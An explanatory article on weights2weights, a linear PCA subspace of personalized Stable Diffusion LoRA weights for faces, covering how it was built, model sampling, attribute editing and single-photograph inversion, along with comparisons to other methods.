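# weights2weights: a linear subspace of personalized diffusion model weights

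## How the space of models is built

weights2weights (w2w) is a space of image-generating models. Every point in it is a list of neural-network weights, and a generator that loads those weights can draw one particular person in whatever scene a text prompt describes. Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*, made the space by fine-tuning a single generator about 65,000 times, each time on one face, and fitting a linear subspace to the weights that came out. They presented the work at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Amil Dravid and Yossi Gandelsman, who share first authorship, were at the University of California, Berkeley, as was Alexei Efros. Kuan-Chieh Wang and Kfir Aberman were at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, where Dravid did part of the work as an intern. Rameen Abdal and Gordon Wetzstein were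 at Stanford.

Since each point is a model, one can pick a new point to get a generator for a person who does not exist, shift a point to give its person a beard, or search for the point that matches a photograph. weights2weights calls this a "meta-latent space". A point in it gives a generator that can make any number of pictures, instead of the single picture that a point gives in an ordinary generator's latent space.

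### Linear spaces of faces before w2w

Computer vision has used linear spaces of faces for decades. In *A Morphable Model for the Synthesis of 3D Faces*, Blanz and Vetter (1999) fitted a 3D face to a single photograph and then rendered it back into the picture heavier, thinner, frowning or smiling. Their model treats a face as a weighted sum of example faces, which works only if the faces are aligned first, so that each number always describes the same spot on the face. The average of two aligned faces is a plausible third face, whereas averaging the pixels of two casual portraits produces a double exposure. In a survey of such models, Egger and colleagues (2019) describe this correspondence as one of the two ideas behind the original, the other being to separate shape and colour from each other and from lighting and camera. The model's statistics came from principal component analysis (PCA),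 which finds the directions along which a dataset varies most.

Similar structure was later found in generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators of the late 2010s. A GAN turns a list of random numbers, the latent code, into a picture. In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) tested whether a flat boundary in the space of latent codes could separate faces with an attribute, such as glasses, from faces without it. They trained a linear classifier for each of five attributes (pose, smile, age, gender and glasses). The classifiers were right more than 95% of the time on 6,000 faces where the attribute was clear-cut, and between 75% and 90% of the time on the full set of 480,000. The boundary can also be used to edit faces. Replacing the code $z$ with $z + \alpha n$, where $n$ is the direction perpendicular to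 the boundary, adds the attribute when $\alpha$ is positive and removes it when $\alpha$ is negative. When the code was moved too far, the face no longer looked like the same person.

*GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) found comparable directions without labels by running PCA on latent codes. In a face generator with 512 latent dimensions, the first 100 components were enough to determine the overall look of the image. Some components mixed concepts, such as the second, which combined head rotation with gender. w2w borrows from both papers, taking its coordinates from PCA and its edit directions from linear classifiers.

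w2w tests whether the weights of separately fine-tuned models also have this kind of structure, and the GAN results give no strong reason to expect it. A GAN is a single network trained to turn every typical latent code into a decent picture, so some order in the codes is unsurprising. In w2w, each of the 65,000 fine-tuning runs uses only its own face, and nothing in the training pushes the runs to agree with one another. They have little in common beyond the starting model and the training recipe.

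### Teaching a generator one face

The generator in question is a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step. To train one, engineers take an image $x$ with a caption, blend it with random noise $\epsilon$, and have the network recover the original. In the notation of Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DreamBooth*, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\, w_t \,\lVert \hat{x}_\theta(\alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon,\; c) - x \rVert^2 \,\right]$$

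Here $c$ is a numerical encoding of the caption, $\theta$ is the network's weights, and $t$ is a randomly drawn time that sets how much noise is added, through $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$. The factor $w_t$ sets how much each noise level counts. Many implementations have the network predict the noise instead of the clean image, which is equivalent to the same task with a different $w_t$. In Stable Diffusion, the family of models that w2w uses, $x$ is a compressed code for the image rather than its pixels. After training, the network generates an image by starting from pure noise and denoising it repeatedly, guided by a prompt.

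Such a model can draw "a dog" but not your dog, because no description is detailed enough to single it out. DreamBooth adds one subject to the model's vocabulary. Ruiz and colleagues took three to five pictures of the subject, captioned each with a phrase like "a [v] dog", and continued training on the loss above. Here [v] stands for a rare word, which they chose because the model has few associations with it to unlearn. The word "dog" lets the model use what it has already learned about dogs, including how they look from angles missing from the pictures.

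Training on a handful of images has two side effects. The model gradually forgets how to draw other dogs, a problem known as language drift, and its pictures of the subject start to repeat the poses in the training set. Ruiz and colleagues countered both with a second term in the loss. Before fine-tuning, they had the original model generate about 1,000 pictures for the plain prompt "a dog". During fine-tuning, the network must also denoise these:

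$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, w_t \lVert \hat{x}_\theta(\alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon,\, c) - x \rVert^2 + \lambda\, w_{t'} \lVert \hat{x}_\theta(\alpha_{t'} x_{pr} + \sigma_{t'} \epsilon',\, c_{pr}) - x_{pr} \rVert^2 \,\right]$$

The pictures $x_{pr}$ and their caption $c_{pr}$ are the model's own earlier output, so the second half (the prior-preservation term) penalises drift from what the model could do before. The constant $\lambda$, which weights2weights sets to 1, balances the two halves.

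A run took about five minutes for Stable Diffusion on one Nvidia A100 chip, so 65,000 runs would take a single chip more than seven months. Storage is the worse problem, because DreamBooth in its original form changes every layer, so each face would need its own copy of the whole model.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, removes most of that burden. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it for large language models. They froze each original weight matrix $W_0$, of size $d \times k$, and trained only a correction to it, so that the layer computes

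$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

where $B$ has size $d \times r$, $A$ has size $r \times k$, and the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. The bet is that adapting to a new task takes only a simple change to each matrix, and for the language model GPT-3, with matrices 12,288 wide, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough. w2w uses rank one. $B$ is then a single column and $A$ a single row, and correcting a 1,280 × 1,280 matrix takes 2,560 numbers in place of 1,638,400. The set of all such columns and rows from one fine-tuning run is an adapter.

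### From a photograph to a vector

Dravid and colleagues started with CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, each labeled yes or no for 40 attributes such as baldness or glasses. For each photograph they used, they generated ten synthetic images of the person with MoA, an image generator that can take a face as input. They then fine-tuned Realistic Vision v5.1 on those ten images, using DreamBooth with rank-1 LoRA. Realistic Vision is a community version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 tuned for photorealistic portraits.

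CelebA has several real photographs of most of its celebrities, but these may be years apart and show different hair, glasses or make-up, and DreamBooth needs a set of pictures in which the subject looks consistent. Ten synthetic images based on one photograph keep the appearance steady, so the labels of that photograph apply to the whole set and to the adapter trained on it. However, each adapter encodes the celebrity as rendered by MoA, so any consistent tendencies in how MoA renders faces pass into all 65,000 adapters and could account for some of the regularity that PCA later finds.

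To turn an adapter into a point, the authors strung all the entries of its $A$ and $B$ matrices into one long vector. The vector holds the two factors separately and not their product $BA$, even though many different pairs of factors give the same product. Each position in the vector corresponds to the same weight in the same layer of every adapter. This alignment comes from the shared base model and is similar to the one Blanz and Vetter needed for faces. Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026), who trained a neural network on the same adapters in *Adapters as Data*, also give the shared base model as the reason the adapters can be compared or blended.

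The denoising network contains 16 attention blocks. Each has a self-attention layer, through which different parts of the image influence one another, and a cross-attention layer, through which the prompt influences the image. Both kinds of layer multiply their inputs by matrices called the query, key and value projections. Dravid and colleagues describe their adapters as sitting in the cross-attention layers, but each released vector has 99,648 entries, about twice as many as adapters in those layers alone would need.

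At rank one, a projection with $k$ inputs and $d$ outputs needs $k + d$ numbers. Take a block in which the image features have width C. The query and value projections in self-attention and the query projection in cross-attention all map C inputs to C outputs, at a cost of 2C each. The cross-attention value projection takes in the encoded prompt, which has width 768, and so costs C + 768. The block total is 7C + 768. Grävinghoff and colleagues give this same breakdown, and over the whole network it comes to exactly the right number:

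| Width C | Blocks | Numbers per block, self- and cross-attention (7C + 768) | Numbers per block, cross-attention only (3C + 768) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 5 | 3,008 | 1,728 |
| 640 | 5 | 5,248 | 2,688 |
| 1,280 | 6 | 9,728 | 4,608 |
| **Whole network** | **16** | **99,648** | **49,728** |

Each vector has 99,648 numbers, which implies that the adapters change the query and value projections in both self-attention and cross-attention layers. Adapting the key and value projections instead, another natural choice, would give 99,456. The inclusion of self-attention matters for working out where in the network a face is stored, because more than half of each vector lies in those layers, which never receive the prompt directly.

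### What the dataset contains

Snap Research's release page for *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* offers the adapters for download as one table with 64,974 rows and 99,648 columns. The page lists the file size as 25.9 gigabytes, or about four bytes per number. A second table in the same format holds 120 adapters for dog breeds, which the paper uses to check whether its findings extend beyond people. The release also includes the attribute labels for every face adapter and the files that define the w2w space.

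The labels are unevenly distributed. Grävinghoff and colleagues report that 48.3% of the adapters are labeled "Male" but only 2.5% are labeled "Bald". None are labeled "Wearing Hat", which suggests that photographs with hats were excluded from the start. The other 39 attributes vary.

Grävinghoff and colleagues counted 9,256 people behind the released adapters, with a median of six adapters each. The abstract by Dravid and colleagues instead describes more than 60,000 models, each fine-tuned on "a different person's visual identity". CelebA has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people, according to Dataset Ninja, a catalogue of image datasets. The w2w adapters therefore cover about 90% of its people and a third of its photographs.

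weights2weights deliberately treats each CelebA photograph as a separate identity, even though some people appear in more than one, because it defines identity as how a person looks, not who the person is. If an actor has a full beard in one picture and is clean-shaven in another, CelebA's labels for the two pictures differ, so an adapter trained on both would have no correct value for "beard".

Including several adapters of the same person is sensible for fitting a space of appearances, and six views of one actor probably add some information about how beards and hairstyles vary. But it weakens any test that holds out adapters at random, because the training data is likely to include another adapter of the same person. Grävinghoff and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in their own experiments, which split the data by adapter rather than by person, and warn that their held-out scores are too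 optimistic as a result.

### Fitting the subspace

With every adapter written as a vector, the rest of the construction is ordinary PCA. The first step is to compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each of the 99,648 entries across the dataset, then subtract the one and divide by the other. Without the division, the layers whose weights happen to vary on the largest scale would dominate everything that follows. PCA then finds the direction $w_1$ along which the standardised vectors spread out most, then the direction $w_2$ of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Keeping the first $m$ directions and discarding the others gives the w2w space. Any point in it has the form

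$$\theta = \mu + \sigma \odot \left(\alpha_1 w_1 + \alpha_2 w_2 + \dots + \alpha_m w_m\right)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The numbers $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_m$ are the coordinates of the model, and setting them all to zero gives the average adapter. To go the other way, from an adapter to its coordinates, one standardises it and takes its dot product with each direction in turn.

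Snap Research supplies the directions as a matrix of 99,648 rows and 10,000 columns, along with the means and standard deviations. A user can keep fewer columns, and the release includes coordinates for all 64,974 adapters on the first 1,000. Using only those columns reduces each model from 99,648 numbers to 1,000. The full 10,000 columns outnumber the people in the dataset, so they must capture some variation among adapters of the same person.

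The hypothesis has two parts. The first is that adapters for faces fill only a thin region of the full 99,648-dimensional space. This is easy to believe, because the same space also contains the dog adapters, adapters for painting styles and adapters for nothing recognisable, and there is no reason to expect a randomly chosen point to be a working model of a person. The second part is a much stronger claim: the thin region is close to flat, so a linear subspace describes it well and most points in that subspace are also valid face models. If the region were strongly curved, like the surface of a ball, a point halfway between two good models could lie well outside it, and mixing two people's weights might produce no person at all.

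PCA returns a set of directions for any cloud of points, curved or flat, so it cannot show which kind the model weights form. Testing this requires taking points in the subspace that no fine-tuning run produced, loading them into a generator, and examining the images it makes.

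## Sampling new models and editing their attributes

### Drawing a model at random

The simplest way to get a model that no fine-tuning run produced is to draw its coordinates at random. For each principal component $k$, Dravid and colleagues computed the mean $m_k$ and standard deviation $s_k$ of that coordinate over the training adapters. They then drew a new value from the matching normal distribution, separately for every component:

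$$\alpha_k \sim \mathcal{N}(m_k,\, s_k^2)$$

The formula then turns the sampled coordinates into weights. PCA starts by subtracting the mean, so each $m_k$ is practically zero and the sampled adapters scatter around the average adapter.

Drawing each coordinate separately makes sense only if the coordinates are independent among real adapters. PCA chooses its directions so that the coordinates are uncorrelated across the dataset, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, points spread evenly around a circle have uncorrelated horizontal and vertical positions, yet drawing the two positions independently would put many points inside the circle, where there is no data. If the coordinates are jointly normal, however, being uncorrelated makes them independent. As evidence of normality, Dravid and colleagues show histograms of the first three components, which look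 like bell curves. They do not check the later components, and components that each follow a bell curve can still depend on each other.

Grävinghoff and colleagues showed how much the choice of coordinates matters. They compressed the adapters with a neural network and sampled new codes by drawing each of a code's 79,872 numbers independently. The faces were well formed, but nearly all of them looked like the same average person. When they instead sampled along 256 principal components of the codes, the faces differed in age, gender, hair and colouring. This is probably because a distinctive face needs many of a code's numbers to shift together, which almost never happens when each is drawn independently. PCA turns each joint shift into a single coordinate.

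Models sampled from w2w space generate realistic faces, and each model generates the same person across images. To check that the samples were not copies of training adapters, Dravid and colleagues found each sample's nearest neighbour, the training adapter whose coordinates have the highest cosine similarity to the sample's. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.) The published pairs show different people who share some features, such as the jawline and eye shape in one pair and facial hair in another.

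This comparison was made by eye on a few examples, with no count of failed samples and no measure of how varied the new faces are. A sampled model was unlikely to copy a training adapter anyway, since hundreds of independent draws would all have to land near that adapter's values. The pictures are more useful as evidence that points between the training adapters are working models, as expected if the region is nearly flat.

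### Finding the direction for a beard

Sampling a model at random gives no control over who appears in its images. Dravid and colleagues found that moving along a single principal component changes age, gender and hair all at once, so the components are poor controls for individual attributes. PCA finds these components using only how much the weights vary, so the information about which variation corresponds to an attribute such as a beard has to come from CelebA's labels.

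To find the direction for an attribute, the authors projected every adapter onto the first 1,000 components. This gives a matrix $D$ with about 65,000 rows, one per adapter, and 1,000 columns. With the labels in a vector $y$ (say +1 for a beard and −1 for none), they solved for the vector $n$ that makes $Dn$ as close as possible to $y$ in the least-squares sense:

$$n = (D^\top D)^{-1} D^\top y$$

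The result is a linear classifier, and $n$ is perpendicular to its boundary, as in the work on GANs by Shen and colleagues. Because PCA coordinates are uncorrelated, $D^\top D$ has zeros everywhere off its diagonal, and each entry of $n$ has a simple formula:

$$n_k = \frac{\sum_i d_{ik}\, y_i}{\sum_i d_{ik}^2}$$

The top measures how closely coordinate $k$ follows the label, and the bottom measures how much the coordinate varies in general. Converting $n$ from coordinates back to weights gives the edit direction, and an edit is one addition:

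$$\theta_{\text{edit}} = \theta + \alpha n$$

Here $\alpha$, without a subscript, is the strength of the edit.

Suppose the dataset held four models, each with only two coordinates. The models at (1, 1) and (1, −1) depict people with beards and are labeled 1, while those at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) depict people without beards and are labeled −1. For the first coordinate, the products with the labels sum to 4 and the squares also sum to 4, so $n_1 = 1$. For the second, the products are 1, −1, −1 and 1, which sum to 0, so $n_2 = 0$. The edit direction is (1, 0). Moving the model at (−1, 1) by $\alpha = 2$ in this direction takes it to (1, 1), which adds a beard and leaves the second coordinate unchanged.

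In their experiments, Dravid and colleagues set the edit strength to the largest projection of any training model onto the edit direction. If the projections follow a bell curve, the largest of the 65,000 lies more than four standard deviations from the mean. The edit is therefore large, roughly the distance from an average face to the most extreme example in the dataset.

The paper also compares different numbers of components and finds 100 too few and 10,000 too many. With 100, much of the variation that sets fine details such as eye shape is probably missing. With 10,000, the formula for $n_k$ suggests that chance agreement with the labels turns into large entries, because it is divided by the very small variance of the late components. The edit would then push hard in directions where real adapters barely differ.

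Ridge regression can also prevent this. It penalises long solutions, which damps the weak directions gradually instead of cutting off the late components. Grävinghoff and colleagues used it to fit directions to the full weights of about 5,700 adapters. At the dataset's overall rate, only about 140 of these would represent bald people, but the baldness direction still took a face smoothly from a full head of hair to none, with skin tone and expression unchanged.

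Some attributes work less well. In their compressed version of the space, Grävinghoff and colleagues scored each direction by the chance that it ranks a random adapter with the attribute above a random one without it. "Male" and "Eyeglasses" scored highest and gave the clearest edits, "Gray Hair" gave a milder one, and "Oval Face" scored much lower and hardly changed the picture. Whether a face counts as oval depends heavily on the labeler, so noisy labels may explain the poor result as much as the weights do.

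### Comparison with prompts and Concept Sliders

One can also ask for an attribute in the prompt, or train a separate adapter for it. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, took the second route. A slider is a LoRA adapter for one attribute, which the user adds to a model at any strength, positive or negative. To train a slider for age, one needs only opposing prompts such as "old person" and "young person". The original model predicts the noise in an image under each prompt, and the difference between its predictions captures what it associates with age. Training then adjusts the slider until its prediction $f(c)$ for a neutral prompt $c$ matches the original prediction $f_0(c)$ plus a multiple of that difference:

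$$f(c) \approx f_0(c) + \eta \sum_{p} \big[ f_0(c_+, p) - f_0(c_-, p) \big]$$

The prompts $c_+$ and $c_-$ describe the two ends of the scale, and $\eta$ sets the size of the shift. The sum runs over traits $p$ that should stay fixed, such as different races, and each trait is added to both prompts. Gandikota and colleagues found that an age slider changed the person's apparent race or gender in 36% of images without these additions and in 10% with them.

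Dravid and colleagues trained text-based sliders and applied them to face adapters that they had held out of training. For the prompting baseline they simply added the attribute to the prompt, as in "chubby [v] person". They kept the prompts and random seeds the same before and after each edit, and compared the images on three measures:

- ID score is the similarity between the embeddings that FaceNet, a face-recognition network, gives to the face before and after the edit. A higher score means the person is easier to recognise.
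- LPIPS measures how different two images look, using the internal responses of an image-recognition network. A lower score means that less of the picture changed.
- CLIP score measures how well an image matches a caption, here one that describes the edit. The values are so small that they must be changes in the score from before to after, which is how Gandikota and colleagues report it. Higher is better.

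The best result in each row is in bold.

| Edit | Measure | Prompting | Concept Sliders | w2w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | ID score ↑ | 0.39 ± 0.08 | 0.33 ± 0.09 | **0.45 ± 0.09** |
| | LPIPS ↓ | **0.30 ± 0.05** | 0.39 ± 0.09 | 0.31 ± 0.03 |
| | CLIP score ↑ | 1.98 ± 0.78 | 3.50 ± 0.68 | **4.13 ± 0.59** |
| Chubby | ID score ↑ | 0.29 ± 0.14 | 0.33 ± 0.09 | **0.45 ± 0.09** |
| | LPIPS ↓ | 0.41 ± 0.05 | 0.38 ± 0.04 | **0.36 ± 0.04** |
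| | CLIP score ↑ | 1.12 ± 0.61 | **2.21 ± 0.61** | 2.16 ± 0.51 |
| Narrow eyes | ID score ↑ | 0.52 ± 0.06 | 0.53 ± 0.04 | **0.72 ± 0.05** |
| | LPIPS ↓ | 0.32 ± 0.03 | 0.30 ± 0.02 | **0.19 ± 0.02** |
| | CLIP score ↑ | 0.17 ± 0.17 | 0.01 ± 0.22 | **0.59 ± 0.19** |

w2w comes out ahead in seven of the nine rows. Prompting has a slightly lower LPIPS for gender, and Concept Sliders a slightly higher CLIP score for chubby, both by margins far smaller than the reported spread.

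ID score and LPIPS are useful mainly for comparing edits of about equal strength, because an edit that changed nothing would score perfectly on both. The comparison is closest to fair for the "chubby" attribute, where the slider and w2w changed the CLIP score by almost the same amount and w2w preserved the face better. For gender, prompting had a slightly better LPIPS than w2w but changed the CLIP score less than half as much.

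The gap in ID score is widest in the narrow-eyes rows, but these are also the least fair comparison with Concept Sliders. Gandikota and colleagues had warned that text alone gives poor control over eye size. They trained their eye slider on before-and-after pictures instead, and it could enlarge the average eye area 2.75 times. Dravid and colleagues tested only the text version, which they chose because it was the most accessible. They also caution that CLIP score is noisy for details this fine.

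The table covers only three attributes and shows each method at a single strength. In the published examples, the sliders often exaggerate, making one man look cartoonishly fat and baby-like, and a weaker setting might have looked better. Human judges still agreed with the overall ranking. In a study by Dravid and colleagues, 25 participants preferred the w2w edits to the alternatives 71.6% and 87.2% of the time.

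w2w also learns its directions from far more data than a text slider does, using tens of thousands of labeled face models rather than prompts alone. The results therefore don't show how much of the benefit comes from editing within a space of models and how much comes from the extra data about faces. Once the adapters exist, w2w can find a new direction with one least-squares calculation, whereas every slider needs its own training run. But a slider can also control things unrelated to faces, such as the weather.

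### Several edits at once

Each edit adds a direction to the model's weights, so several edits can be combined by adding several directions. Dravid and colleagues gave one person flat eyebrows, then bangs, then straight hair, and gave another a changed jawline, eye bags and narrow eyes. In the published images the people remain recognisable, and a bystander in one scene stays the same. The evidence is again a handful of pictures. Gandikota and colleagues likewise illustrate combinations of up to 50 sliders.

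The edits change the model rather than a single image, so they carry over to new prompts and random seeds. Snap Research demonstrates this with interactive sliders on its project page. The code for *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* can save a model as a list of coordinates or as a standard LoRA file, which other image-generation software can load.

An edit can still disturb an image's layout. To limit this, Dravid and colleagues start generating with the original weights and switch to the edited ones partway through, once the composition is largely settled. Gandikota and colleagues do the same with sliders and find that switching later preserves more of the image but weakens the edit.

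Combining edits works best when the directions are disentangled, meaning that each one changes its own attribute and little else. This depends on the data. If the toy dataset had only a bearded model at (1, 1) and a clean-shaven one at (−1, −1), either coordinate would predict the beard perfectly. The shortest least-squares solution would be (½, ½), so adding a beard would also change the second coordinate. Including another bearded model at (1, −1) would bring the direction back to (1, 0), because only the first coordinate would still predict the beard perfectly.

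Larger datasets contain more such counterexamples. Dravid and colleagues rebuilt the space with different numbers of models, from about ten up to the full set, and measured the absolute cosine similarity between every pair of attribute directions. The average fell as they added models. The similarity also fell for attributes that tend to go together in real people, such as "Male" and "Beard", "Young" and "Bald", and "Black Hair" and "Pale Skin".

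Geometry alone explains some of this fall. PCA on ten models gives at most nine directions, so the directions for dozens of attributes must all lie in a nine-dimensional space. Two random directions have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.27 in nine dimensions and about 0.025 in 1,000. The early part of the curve would therefore drop even if the labels were meaningless.

A small angle between weight directions also doesn't guarantee a clean edit in the image. The authors acknowledge that attributes which occur together, such as gender and facial hair, can stay entangled. In Grävinghoff and colleagues' experiments, the "Male" direction changed hair length, jawline and facial hair together. One can subtract the part of a beard direction that points along the gender direction, but must first decide which attributes should be separate.

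CelebA's labels also limit which directions w2w can find. *SliderSpace* (2025) uses no labels. Given a model and a prompt, it looks for independent directions that cover the main ways the model's images for that prompt vary.

### Merging adapters and learning preferences

The result of adding whole adapters together depends on what they encode. When Dravid and colleagues merged two identities, the new model drew a blend of the two people. When Grävinghoff and colleagues moved in small steps along the straight line between two adapters, one face gradually turned into the other, with valid faces throughout. This is consistent with the region of face models being nearly flat, although both results rest on selected examples.

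Dravid and colleagues found that an adapter for an artistic style lies roughly at right angles to w2w space, so adding it to a face model hardly changes the coordinates that encode the person. The merged model draws the same person in the new style. But a random vector with 99,648 entries would also lie nearly at right angles to a given 1,000-dimensional subspace, with only about 1% of its squared length inside it. The angle alone therefore does not explain why the two adapters combine so well, and the images are better evidence that they do.

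All of these adapters came from a single training recipe. In *ImageGem*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025) tried the same approach on adapters that thousands of hobbyists had made using their own methods. Their dataset comes from Civitai, a website where people share image models, and covers 242,000 LoRAs and 57,000 users. The adapters vary in rank, so their vectors have different lengths and PCA cannot be applied to them directly. Guo and colleagues used singular value decomposition to reduce each adapter to its strongest rank-1 component.

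This step loses some of the adapters' effect. The researchers measured how similar each adapter's images were to those of the unmodified model, and the average rose from 0.756 for the full adapters to 0.811 for the reduced ones. By that measure, the reduction undoes more than a fifth of the change the adapters made.

In their first test, Guo and colleagues looked for a direction from anime to realistic pictures of people, starting from 23,000 adapters for Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model than the one w2w uses. The creators' tags were unreliable, so the researchers used CLIP to label the adapters by comparing their sample images with descriptions of the two styles. The resulting direction worked smoothly both ways. An alternative version, limited to the value projections in the attention layers of 857 rank-16 adapters, could turn anime into realistic images but did poorly in reverse.

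They then fitted a direction for each user's taste. They picked nine typical images from the user's history and had a vision-language model describe what the images had in common. They labeled each adapter as preferred or not according to how well its sample images matched the description, and fitted a linear classifier as in w2w. Moving an adapter along the user's direction made its images more like the ones the user had made before.

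The test covered only a few users, with two starting adapters for each. CLIP and a vision-language model judged the results, but the same kinds of tools produced the labels, and the paper does not report asking the users themselves. Guo and colleagues also found too few adapters for less popular subjects, such as scenery, to build a useful space for them.

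## Recovering a model from one photograph

Getting a model of a new person requires finding the right point in w2w space from pictures of that person, and often there is only one. DreamBooth needs several. With a single photograph, its loss doesn't separate the person from the picture, because a network that redraws the same pose, lighting and background whenever the prompt contains "[v]" gets a loss at least as low as one that has learned the face. When Dravid and colleagues trained DreamBooth on one photograph, the models produced either a damaged version of it or random people.

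Longer training makes the problem worse. Shrestha, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning-Free Personalization of Text to Image Generation via Hypernetworks*, sampled a DreamBooth model at different stages of training with the prompt "a person as a top gun pilot". The likeness kept improving, but the images matched the prompt less and less. The usual remedy is to stop training early, which loses some of the likeness.

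### Searching within the space

w2w inversion keeps the ordinary denoising loss and restricts where the answer may lie. It adjusts only the coordinates of a point in w2w space:

$$\min_{\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_m}\; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[\, w_t\, \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) \rVert^2 \,\right] \quad\text{with}\quad \theta = \mu + \sigma \odot \sum_{k=1}^{m} \alpha_k w_k$$

Here $x_t$ is the photograph with noise $\epsilon$ mixed in, $c$ is the caption containing "[v] person", and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of the noise. As before, the factor $w_t$ weights the noise levels; it is unrelated to the components $w_k$. Dravid and colleagues set $m$ to 10,000.

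Writing $L$ for the loss, the chain rule gives the slope for each coordinate:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_k} = w_k \cdot \left(\sigma \odot \nabla_\theta L\right)$$

Inversion follows only the part of the rescaled gradient that lies along the 10,000 components. Ordinary fine-tuning would follow the full gradient $\nabla_\theta L$, including whatever helps the network reproduce this one picture.

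Restricting the model to w2w space supplies knowledge of faces that a single photograph lacks. A frontal portrait contains almost no information about the person's profile, but the adapters used to build the space were each trained on ten pictures of one person. An adapter could not learn a background as part of the person if it changed between those pictures, so the adapters presumably vary much more in eyes, jaws and hair than in scenery. A model restricted to their main directions of variation would then have little capacity to memorise a particular wall or window. Blanz and Vetter's face model used the same principle to fill in the unseen side of a head.

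Inversion also drops DreamBooth's prior-preservation term. The adapters that define the space were trained with it, and Dravid and colleagues argue that any point in the space inherits the benefit.

The search runs for 400 passes over the single image. Its only penalty on large coordinates is a weight decay of $10^{-10}$, which is too small to matter, so only the subspace and the short run keep the result close to the faces in the dataset.

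### Results on 100 faces

Dravid and colleagues inverted 100 random portraits from FFHQ, a dataset of photographs from Flickr. They generated images of each person from varied prompts and computed the ID score against the original photograph. For comparison, they ran DreamBooth with rank-1 LoRA, once on the single photograph and once on a set of images of the same person.

| Method | Input | Numbers trained | Time on one A100 | ID score |
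|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth | One photograph | 99,648 | 200 s | 0.43 ± 0.03 |
| w2w inversion | One photograph | 10,000 | 55 s | 0.64 ± 0.01 |
| DreamBooth | Several images | 99,648 | 220 s | 0.69 ± 0.01 |

Inversion closes about four-fifths of the gap between the two DreamBooth results in a quarter of the time. The comparison with single-image DreamBooth is the most informative because both methods use the same photograph, base model and adapter format, so the large difference must come from the restricted search and its accompanying settings.

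Dravid and colleagues call the multi-image result a "pseudo-upper bound", but a model trained on several real photographs might well score higher. The extra images are synthetic pictures that MoA generated from the same photograph, as in the construction of the training set, so they add no new facts about the person. The multi-image models also tended to look less realistic than the inverted ones, which the ID score doesn't measure. Dravid and colleagues suspect that the synthetic training images caused this.

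The savings in time and parameters leave out the time needed to build the space and the parameters needed to store it. Inversion is 165 seconds faster per face than multi-image DreamBooth, so it would take about 87,000 faces to save as much time as the 65,000 fine-tuning runs took. Each person needs only 10,000 numbers, but the matrix that turns them into weights has almost a billion entries. Neither requirement matters much to someone who downloads the finished space.

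A second comparison covers two methods built for single photographs. Celeb-Basis searches the text encodings that the generator takes as input for one that represents the person, and doesn't change the generator's weights. IP-Adapter FaceID adds small trained modules that let the generator take a face as well as a prompt, and needs no training for a new person. w2w scored 0.64 ± 0.01, IP-Adapter FaceID 0.62 ± 0.02, and Celeb-Basis 0.60 ± 0.02.

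These gaps are small, and the one to IP-Adapter is no larger than the reported spread. But in a study with 20 participants, they chose w2w over Celeb-Basis 86.6% of the time and over IP-Adapter 77.2% of the time. Each participant saw ten people, with three images per method from the same prompt.

The two results differ because they measure different things. Users had to choose the set of images that best met three criteria together: likeness, agreement with the prompt, and variety. A method that kept repeating the photograph's pose could match w2w on likeness and still lose. The choices support the conclusion that users preferred the w2w images overall, by a wide margin. They can't establish Dravid and colleagues' conclusion that users found the w2w images truer to the person, because each choice combined all three criteria.

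### How many components, and how many models

The number of components sets the search's degrees of freedom. With 1,000, the model underfits and doesn't draw a consistent person, while with 20,000 it overfits and produces distorted close-ups that resemble the source photograph regardless of the random seed. Dravid and colleagues chose 10,000 mainly by looking at images like these, and supported the choice with a plot of ID score against the number of components.

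Edit directions, by contrast, worked best with 1,000 components. Inversion needs more because it has to capture what distinguishes one face from all others, and much of that information is evidently in the late components. An inverted model is still easy to edit, since an edit changes its first 1,000 coordinates and leaves the other 9,000 unchanged.

Likeness also improves with the number of adapters used to build the space. Dravid and colleagues rebuilt it from datasets of different sizes, inverted the same 100 portraits each time, and found that the average ID score rose towards the multi-image result as the dataset grew. They attribute this to more adapters spanning a wider range of faces. Part of the rise must also come from the extra components that a larger dataset allows.

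### Paintings, cartoons and unusual faces

All the adapters were trained on photorealistic pictures, so w2w space has no obvious direction for brushstrokes or ink outlines. When Dravid and colleagues inverted paintings, sketches and cartoons, the resulting models generated realistic people with similar features. One kept the original's blonde hairstyle and nose, another the jawline and lips, and a third the head shape and big nose. With new prompts, the models could then show the same person playing tennis, writing at a desk, or in a painting again. These are selected examples, and they can't be scored against a correct answer because nobody knows what a cartoon character would look like as a real person.

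The same behaviour is a fault when the input is a photograph of a real person whose features are rare in the dataset. Dravid and colleagues show cases where inversion fails to capture such people and returns the closest face the space can represent. The result is still a plausible person, so a viewer cannot tell from the image alone that it shows someone else. An average over 100 portraits can also hide large differences between groups, and inversion is most likely to fail for people who least resemble the celebrities in CelebA.

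Inversion doesn't always fail on rare kinds of faces. In one published example, it captured the main features of a small child, although CelebA has almost no babies. Combinations of adult faces can apparently represent some faces well outside the data. Dravid and colleagues expect a larger and more diverse set of adapters to reduce the failures.

### Predicting the adapter directly

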